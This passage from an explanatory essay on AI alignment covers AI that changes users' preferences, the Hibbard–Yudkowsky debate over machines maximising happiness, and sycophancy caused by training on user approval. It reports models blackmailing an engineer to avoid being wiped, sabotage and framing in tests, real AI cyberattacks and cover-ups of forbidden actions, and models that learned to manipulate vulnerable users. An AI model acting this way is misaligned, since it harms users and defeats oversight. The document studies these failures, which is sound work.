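| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI must not affect how preferences develop | Friends, but only if seeing them doesn't change her | Often allows only inaction |
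| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Friends | Plans badly and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Friends, if these two Rosas are the only possible ones | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems already resemble some of these definitions. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is more like final reward. (The section "What chatbots trained on user approval do to wellbeing" covers experiments on users.)

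One of their theorems shows that the result for Rosa under real-time reward does not depend on my choice of numbers. It covers cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than any average available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Making the AI plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead will offer clickbait, because it cannot foresee that users will lose trust in its recommendations.

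Judging everything by the person's initial preferences seems safer in one way, since the AI gains nothing by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy, but it can also reinforce harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user named Charlie approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later.

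Initial reward can also lead an AI to change someone's preferences as a side effect. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds he hates the life, now scoring it −10 at every step. The assistant still keeps him working as a poet, because initial reward counts only his earlier judgement.

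Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows an AI to influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose that without the app, Rosa would see friends on three evenings and spend the other seven alone, and that neither the present Rosa nor the changed Rosa values the evenings alone. The present Rosa would give that month 24, and the changed Rosa would give it 9. Both prefer the friends plan, so it passes, but the app plan fails because the present Rosa gives it only 20. So far, ParetoUD gives the answer most people would want.

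But suppose the app could also turn Rosa into a hermit, who values an evening alone at 9 and any other evening at 3. The hermit would give the month without the app 72 and the friends plan 30, so she would veto the friends plan, even though Rosa is not a hermit and the app is not going to make her one. The more ways an AI could change people, the more of these hypothetical people could veto its plans, so a very persuasive AI might not be allowed to do anything. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many domains the AI will be permitted only to do nothing, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether the system should exist.

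They also argue that the mathematics sometimes cannot show which changes are good. Rosa's table could instead describe Len, a heavy drinker, with evenings at the pub in place of evenings with friends, and evenings at the piano in place of evenings with the app. A teacher leads Len to lose interest in the pub and love the piano. Every number is the same, but most people would now favour the plan that changes him.

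### Why a ban on changing people does not work

A simpler rule would forbid AI systems from changing what people want, and it would have some public support. In the survey reported in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or feared bias.

A ban would also rule out much of what people value in a helper. A good teacher gives pupils interests they never had. Therapy can end a man's wish to avoid everyone he knows, and antidepressants can bring back his appetite and his pleasure in company. Many people are grateful for such changes, and producing them may be the whole purpose of an AI tutor or therapist. Even the friends plan might break the rule, since Rosa's new friends could get her interested in rock climbing.

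An AI that people use every day could not obey the ban either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people form many of their preferences while they act, choose and answer questions. For example, after making a choice, people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak. Even an app that only lists three ideas for Rosa's evening will have some effect on what she comes to like.

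A ban would also protect preferences that other people have already distorted. An AI adviser that was forbidden to influence the younger Vasanti could not have told her that she had rights. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* therefore gives AI systems duties to avoid causing illegitimate changes in values and to avoid preventing legitimate ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the same difficulty in developers' data. When someone's answers to moral questions change over time, the new answers may reflect more careful thought, or the person may have stopped considering all the information. Developers should follow the first kind of change and might want to ignore the second, but they have to know why the answers changed to tell the two apart.

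### Tests for acceptable change

People in this debate often ask whether the person consented to the change beforehand, whether they endorse it afterwards, and whether it came about through reasons they could inspect. The table applies these three tests to four cases.

| Change | Consent beforehand | Endorsement afterwards | Reasons the person could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child learns to read and comes to love novels | No | Usually | Few at the time |
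| A depressed man takes antidepressants and wants company again | Yes | Often | For taking the pills, but not for the new wish |
| Rosa comes to prefer the app | Only to using it | Yes | Few or none |
| A treatment makes people want to lie still and be glad they had it | Perhaps | Always | None |

Consent matters most to Laukkonen and colleagues. They distinguish guidance that users authorise to align their actions with their own higher goals from goals that someone else sets for them. But people often cannot tell what they are agreeing to. Rosa, for example, agreed to chat with a program without knowing that she would lose interest in her friends. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which consenting to an AI system limits a person's later choices in ways they could not fully appreciate at the time.

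Even informed consent may not settle which of a person's conflicting wishes an AI should follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant keeps to the original agreement, it overrules her current instruction.

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints, one of which is that the person endorses the change afterwards. They would judge the whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. The treatment in the last row passes this test because it produces the approval along with the change. Later judgements can still be informative, since Vasanti's current view of her marriage seems more trustworthy than the view she had while in it. Later approval is useful evidence when nobody chose the change in order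 to obtain it. If an AI selects changes by how much approval they will produce, that approval is no longer useful evidence, just as exam marks become a poor measure of learning when teachers teach to the test.

Reasons that can be inspected are a better safeguard against the treatment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses working rules to decide when an AI has distorted a user's values. The rules exclude genuine moral learning, in which users reflect on the AI's view, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the result represents their own values. That feeling alone would be weak evidence of learning, because someone altered to approve of the alteration would feel the same, but a transcript can also show whether the user reflected.

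This test has gaps. The depressed man did not reason his way to wanting company, so the test has to apply to his decision to take the pills. A skilled persuader can also mislead people with true statements. The app could tell Rosa that her friends cancelled twice last month and that it never has. She could check both claims and still end up with a very one-sided picture.

Kanwal and Tran's other four constraints deal with some of these gaps:

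- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. The app could satisfy it by removing the value Rosa places on friendship, which would end the conflict with her wish to stay in.
- **Bounded influence** caps how far the AI moves someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have been, both at any one time and in total.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the AI to make a person's factual beliefs less accurate. It would stop the app from telling Rosa that her friends dislike her, but not from choosing which truths to mention.
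- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the AI to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. This could protect Rosa's friendships at first, but the protection would weaken once the app was confident that she preferred its company.

Under the cap on total influence, a lasting recovery could count as worse than a larger, temporary disturbance. This is because Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between the two sets of preferences at every step, so a change uses more of the allowance the longer it lasts. A therapy that shifted someone's preferences by 2 units for 50 weeks would use 100 units, while a shift of 5 units that wore off after 10 weeks would use 50. Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting, so designers could avoid this problem by comparing the AI with a human therapist instead of with no treatment. But somebody would then have to decide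 which human influence is acceptable.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) puts more weight on whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The child who learns to read gains options and can later give up novels. Nobody would stop the people in the last row of the table from getting up, but the treatment has removed every wish to do so. A right to leave therefore protects people only if the AI has not taken away their ability to reconsider.

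None of these tests can be turned into a simple formula, but people manage without one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because we generally help friends whose wishes change in ways they find acceptable. The comparison is less reassuring for an optimiser, because a friend who wants Rosa to be happy does not search through every possible change to her character for the one that would make her report the most satisfaction.

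## Teaching a machine to recognise happiness, and making it care

People can usually tell whether a friend is happy without a formula for happiness. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed that machines could learn to do the same from examples, and that human happiness could then serve as their reward. Over the 25 years since, the argument about his proposal has gradually shifted from whether a machine could learn the right idea of happiness to whether it would act on that idea.

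### Hibbard's two designs

Hibbard proposed giving machines emotions that would make them want people to be happy. He preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought contained ambiguities that nobody could resolve. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email to Hibbard, quotes the passage that sets out the plan. Engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which receive a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when people are unhappy. The intelligent machines also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and treat those predictions as rewards.

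By 2004 Hibbard thought it would be safer for the recogniser to go on learning, because intelligent machines would change the world it had learned from. As Hibbard (2006) explained in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, the new design had two sets of learning processes:

- One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises.
- The other set learns how to behave. Its reward is human happiness, as the recognising processes currently define it.

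Suppose such a machine plans a birthday party for a girl called Priya and takes her fixed smile for delight. Her brother tells it that she is only being polite. The processes that recognise happiness revise their model of it, and the processes that control the machine's behaviour stop planning parties.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) also said that by happiness he meant long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. He wanted the machine to give most weight to the distant future and work hardest for the least happy people. It would count anyone who died as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing people it could not make happy.

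### Tiny smiling faces

In a draft chapter he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine built to the 2001 design would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. If the recogniser accepted a picture of a smile as a smile, a machine that could build with molecules would get far more reward from pictures than from people.

Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's scenario was absurd, because it seemed to require a machine that could take over the galaxy but couldn't tell a drawing from a face. He argued that engineers who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and no human mistakes a molecular smiley for a happy person.

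In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that telling two things apart is different from putting them in the right category. Any computer can tell a smiley from a human face, because the two images contain different pixels. But nothing in the pixels shows whether the smiley should count as a smile. The machine has to infer the category from its examples, and a great many different categories will fit them.

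Many different definitions of a smile can fit the same training pictures. Suppose a machine describes everything it sees by three yes-or-no features: whether it has an upturned mouth, whether it is a living person and whether it is bigger than a coin. The features have eight possible combinations, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to divide them into smiles and other things. The training pictures show smiling people, frowning people and boats, which settles three of the eight combinations. That leaves 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 definitions that agree with every picture, and half of them include a tiny lifeless object with an upturned mouth.

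The numbers for real pictures are far larger. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. More examples rule out some of these ways but still leave a vast number. Which one a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its learning method to favour some ways of extending a category over others.

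Yudkowsky adds that developers could not correct this mistake in time. While the machine was too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody would tell it that they didn't count. Once it was powerful enough to make them, the developers' frowns would reduce its reward far less than trillions of tiny faces would increase it.

This argument proves that examples alone cannot determine the meaning of happiness, but not that a machine would get the meaning wrong. A child who has seen a few hundred smiles faces the same enormous number of possible definitions and still learns the one that other people use. So the dispute depends on whether machines would have an inductive bias similar to ours, which nobody could test in 2006.

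### Rewarding agreement

Hibbard gave a better reply ten days after his first. He pointed out that people constantly rely on agreeing about categories, and that there is a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He also objected to Yudkowsky's use of the army tank detector story, since he had never proposed using neural networks of that kind. Reinforcement learning is a type of problem that many algorithms can solve, and he believed the human brain is one of them. He therefore wanted Yudkowsky to show that every such system must fail, instead of picking one that fails for trivial reasons.

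Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs. A machine rewarded for agreement can manufacture it, perhaps with tiny molecular loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In *Magical Categories*, he imagines the machine mass-producing whatever it classifies as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

The 2004 design is safer than Yudkowsky acknowledges as long as people can notice mistakes, as Priya's brother did. Its weakness is that the beings it currently recognises as human decide what it will recognise as human next. If it ever recognised something that always agreed with it and was easy to produce, those new "humans" could approve more of the same. Hibbard relied on the early recogniser to keep them out. It would probably exclude loudspeakers, but simulated people would be harder to classify, as would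 real people whom the machine had altered until they agreed with it.

Yudkowsky argues that even a machine with exactly Hibbard's idea of a smile would behave well only as long as it had to please people to make them smile, and would later wire their faces into permanent smiles. Robin Lee Powell, who took part in the same email discussion, made a similar point about happiness, saying the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on.

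Hibbard answered that nobody would call such people satisfied with their lives. He said we recognise long-term satisfaction in people who are active, love someone, do meaningful work and have interesting conversations, and the machine would recognise it in the same way. Powell replied that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas the machine would care only about what made them happy. Hibbard thought this a false contrast, because what people say and how they live also express their happiness.

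Hibbard's answer makes the proposal more attractive but harder to carry out. Happiness now includes love, work, conversation and people's stated wishes, and the recogniser has to learn how these fit together, even in situations that no one has met before. Yudkowsky's example of such a situation is the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a bitter dispute over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine what to do in her case, because life support did not exist then and nobody had needed to consider when to end it. A recogniser of happiness would have the same difficulty with the new kinds of mind that a powerful machine could create.

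### A machine that knows it can be wrong

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, turned Hibbard's complaint into a general objection. The nanny is an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip despite their protests. Loosemore argues that no coherent machine could behave like this.

Any machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know a good deal about its own limits. It would know that its abstract concepts apply to the world only vaguely, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probability estimates contain errors. It would also know that it has to cut long calculations short, and that its conclusions may depend on where it stops. Suppose the programmers tell the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, and that its drip, a plan that badly violates their intentions, is a perfect example of a design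 error. The story can continue only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, once the machine reaches a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt its reasoning. But the machine also knows it is fallible, so it would contain a contradiction. He expects a superintelligent machine would notice this and redesign itself to be safe.

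Loosemore traces the doctrine to one style of AI, which reasons with explicit statements and has its goal written in the same form. He prefers systems in which large numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once. No single statement determines what such a system does, so a badly worded one can do less damage. He points out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the explicit kind, while about seven billion humans were already examples of the other kind.

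Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already answered an earlier version of this objection. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the main steps of his answer. Bensinger argues that programmers have to write the machine's objective at the start, when they only partly understand human values. The machine may later come to understand those values perfectly, but it will still follow the original objective exactly, regardless of what the programmers meant by it.

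The programmers might try ordering the machine to drop its first objective and adopt good values as soon as it understands what they are. Bensinger replies that someone has to write this order in code too. The code needs criteria for recognising good values, and if those are slightly wrong, the machine will adopt the wrong values.

Bensinger is right that the nanny involves no contradiction. Loosemore lists ways a machine can be wrong about facts. When the programmers protest, the machine can learn, with complete confidence, that they never wanted a drip. If its objective is a fixed measure of pleasure, it can also be right that the drip scores highest. MIRI's research agenda, which Barnett quotes, gives a human parallel. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent. Similarly, the machine would have no motive to redesign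 itself, since a safer version would produce less of what its objective measures.

Loosemore's argument is stronger when a machine's makers have built their own approval into its design. In 2011 Yudkowsky considered adding code that would check the machine's goals against what the programmers wanted, and warned that the machine might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire them before consulting them. A machine instructed to maximise the programmers' satisfaction could do that effectively by rewiring them, but a machine that must take no action without their approval would be forbidden to rewire them unless they had approved it. Designers would still have to define approval, but the approval requirement gives the machine much less reason to tamper with it.

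The seven billion humans Loosemore uses as examples show that an intelligent system need not take its goals literally. They are weaker support for his argument, however, because many people have understood exactly what others wanted and still done something else.

### What language models changed

Language models learned to understand English sentences years before any machine could control the planet. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been right, people would have had almost no time to use a machine that understood them before it became too powerful to correct.

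These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of happy and miserable people and of people mistaking one for the other. If asked whether a smiley face carved on a grain of sand is happy, a current chatbot will answer no. If asked about a man who smiles all day because of an electrode in his brain, it will give most of the doubts that a thoughtful person would. Hibbard was right to expect that machines could learn the human consensus on happiness, at least for ordinary cases and many strange ones.

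Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that MIRI's researchers should think alignment is easier than they once did. He distinguishes three achievements that people often confuse. An AI might understand human values but still be useless as a guide to them, because it might lie or stay silent. It might also give people a usable specification of those values, by telling them on request how good or bad an outcome is. And it might care about producing good outcomes. Barnett claims that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had come close to providing the specification, judging outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he accepts that MIRI always expected AI to understand them eventually.

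According to Barnett, MIRI's reply is that specification was never the main worry, because nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal. Barnett answers by citing MIRI's earlier statements. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares said that Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room because it was told to fill a cauldron, is a fairly realistic picture of AI. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect models to become so good at language so early.

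Barnett seems to be right about the history. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem of safe AI as communicating the boundaries of words like "good" to a machine, and language models have solved much of that problem. But the essay is mostly about cases that nobody has imagined yet, and for those Barnett's standard of ordinary human accuracy may be too low. Somebody chatting with a model may never come across the one possible future that it wildly overrates. An optimiser that maximised the model's ratings would seek that future out, like the agent at the railway junction that chose the collision.

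Language models have refuted the claim that nobody could convey the everyday idea of happiness to a machine, but this does not make the idea safe for a strong optimiser to maximise. It also does not settle what the models themselves will pursue, which Yudkowsky now considers the source of most of the danger.

### Strange motives and safe behaviour

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose what an AI will want. As Carlsmith summarises their view, current training methods produce strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards during training, but would lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in unfamiliar conditions. This argument applies even if nobody writes down a bad definition of happiness, because developers could reward exactly the right behaviour and still get a machine that behaved well for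 the wrong reasons.

A page in the book's online supplement, *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, describes an AI whose only goal is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. The AI may understand everything about happiness, including why people value it, but this gives it no reason to act differently because its goal includes only cubes. Similarly, an excellent driver may not want to go to any of the places you care about.

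The cubes are a good answer to anyone who thinks, like Loosemore, that such a machine must be confused. They are not evidence that training on human writing would produce one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, disputes that step in an essay from a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (He wrote it shortly before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, a move he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).)

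Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who care about many other things. Carlsmith replies that natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, since nobody had the concept until recently. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text before developers start to shape its conduct. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely, though not certain, to guide what the model does.

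He also complains that pessimists count each incident of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. A system can be alien and still dependable. Image-recognition systems can misread doctored pictures that would not fool any person, yet many work well enough for practical use.

Still, Carlsmith expects AI systems to have rather strange motives. He accepts that if a machine with even slightly wrong long-term goals pursued them as hard as possible, the resulting world would have almost no value by human standards. His main reply is that nobody needs to build that machine. Developers could instead aim for AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses certain actions, such as deceiving its operators or resisting being switched off. An AI can refuse to seize power without a perfect idea of what makes life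 good.

This is a plausible route to safer AI, but it abandons Hibbard's proposal. Carlsmith's optimism depends on not giving a powerful machine human happiness, or any other imperfect account of the good, to maximise over the long term. He concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might look for a harmful plan that its prohibitions narrowly fail to cover. He also says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to reject power.

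### Whether trained values carry over

Researchers can now test part of this dispute by training a model to behave well in some situations and observing it in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind at Anthropic, run after the company found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model learns from emails that the man about to wipe it is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him. Other tests give a model the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

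Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three tests. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
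| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the 15 per cent row showed the right behaviour in situations close to the tests, but the improvement was small. Examples that included good reasons worked much better. The advice was the most surprising success, because the AI in those conversations faces no temptation. A person asks for help with a difficult choice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19 per cent.

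Those principles come from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values and conduct the company intends for Claude. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

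Training on the tests themselves lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve the model's results in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in them. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of failure in 2006. The examples were correct and the model passed the obvious test, but it had learned something narrower than its makers intended.

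Experiments have also shown the effect of inductive bias. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but first had them read different documents about the values they were supposed to have. The models then generalised from the same examples to different values. So examples alone don't determine a model's values, as Yudkowsky argued, but developers can influence which values it learns from them. He wrote that there were deep ways to address the problem but no quick patches, and explaining the reasons behind the examples seems to be a partial remedy.

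*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also reports encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these faults, whereas Yudkowsky worries about harmful possibilities that nobody has thought to test.

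By December 2026, Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. These problems are consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over and others don't, but they suggest that the best results in that study were not yet typical.

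The experiments also don't show directly what a model cares about. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may be guided by something like concern for him, or by a habit of acting as a well-behaved AI would. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as if they had not fully taken on the character they had learned. Finding out why a model acts as it does may also become harder. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read what it does write may miss what led to a decision.

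Hubinger (2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. His optimism about current models fits what Hibbard expected, since they have picked up a great deal of human decency from human examples. Neither this nor the blackmail experiments show what such a system would do if it had the power to remake people's lives and a score for how happy they were.

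Kutasov and colleagues add a more immediate warning that good values learned early do not make up for bad rewards later. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. Developers often train chatbots on users' approval, which can be a bad reward because users sometimes prefer flattery to the truth.

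## What chatbots trained on user approval do to wellbeing

Sycophancy is when an AI agrees with or praises a user more than is warranted. It is probably the closest everyday example of what happens when an AI optimises a proxy for good experience, in this case users' approval. The comparison with a superoptimiser is loose, because nobody has told these chatbots to maximise wellbeing and they have little power over anyone's life. But studying them can show whether users' approval at the time matches how those users fare later.

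### How a slight preference becomes a habit of agreeing

Suppose Owen tells a chatbot that he has stopped speaking to his brother over an unpaid loan of £40, and that he thinks he was right. One possible reply agrees with him, and another suggests that he ring his brother. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training favours one kind of reply over the other. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences.) It has three steps:

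1. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores replies. The gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one reply to the other.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

In the most common kind of reward model, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first reply. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the reply that agrees with Owen, its score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised version of the third step, training changes the chatbot's odds of agreeing as follows, where *β* is how hard the developers push for a high score:

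odds after training = odds before training × e^(*β* × score gap)

If the chatbot had only these two replies and originally gave each half the time, the results would be:

| Strength of optimisation (*β*) | How often the chatbot agrees with Owen |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Four in ten raters preferred the advice to ring his brother, but after strong optimisation Owen would almost never see it. If six in ten had preferred it, the same training would have nearly eliminated the reply that agreed with him.

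To test whether reward models favour replies that endorse a user's mistake or replies that correct it, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies of each kind and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

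Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Owen, for instance, is a poor judge of advice about his own quarrel.

Researchers at Meta found a weaker preference for agreement than this account might suggest (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026). *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three large collections of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Most often the two replies were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

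The collections differed more when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, and −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values from people in five countries. This fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own questions, although the collections differ in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these choices, so they did not test how much training would amplify a small preference.

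The researchers tested another possible cause of sycophancy. Developers sometimes replace human raters with an AI judge that follows a written marking scheme. The researchers picked 20 appealing qualities that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had an AI write the schemes. The scheme for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on schemes that rewarded these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent when the schemes rewarded the opposite qualities. The difference is small, but it shows how a written definition of a good quality can leave out honesty.

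### Why later effects rarely reach the training signal

Owen can rate a reply within seconds, but it may take months to find out whether the reply damaged his relationship with his brother. Anderson and colleagues explain why developers rarely train on such later effects. Raters usually judge a single conversation, and a company would have to contact users again to learn what happened next. Even if Owen reported at Christmas that he and his brother were no longer speaking, the developers would not know which, if any, of the many replies he had read were responsible. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Developers therefore tend to train on immediate ratings, which are plentiful.

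Commercial incentives push in the same direction, because companies want users to return even when those users would be better off needing the chatbot less. The ratings also leave out other people affected by the advice, such as Owen's brother, who has a lot to lose if it is bad.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened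 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained that it called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

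OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The trial with users was badly suited to catching the problem because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win those ratings would also do well in the trial. This is an instance of Goodhart's law in which the developers used the same measure as both the target and the check.

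OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials went well. The explanation of the cause is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company thought only that user ratings had probably contributed.

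OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which gives some support to people who trust engineers to test and revise their systems. But this flattery was easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that produced a kind that would be much harder to detect. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

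A tester who read 50 random conversations with such a model would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training on feedback can produce, but not whether any company has released a model like this.

### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 released chatbot models take the user's side. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

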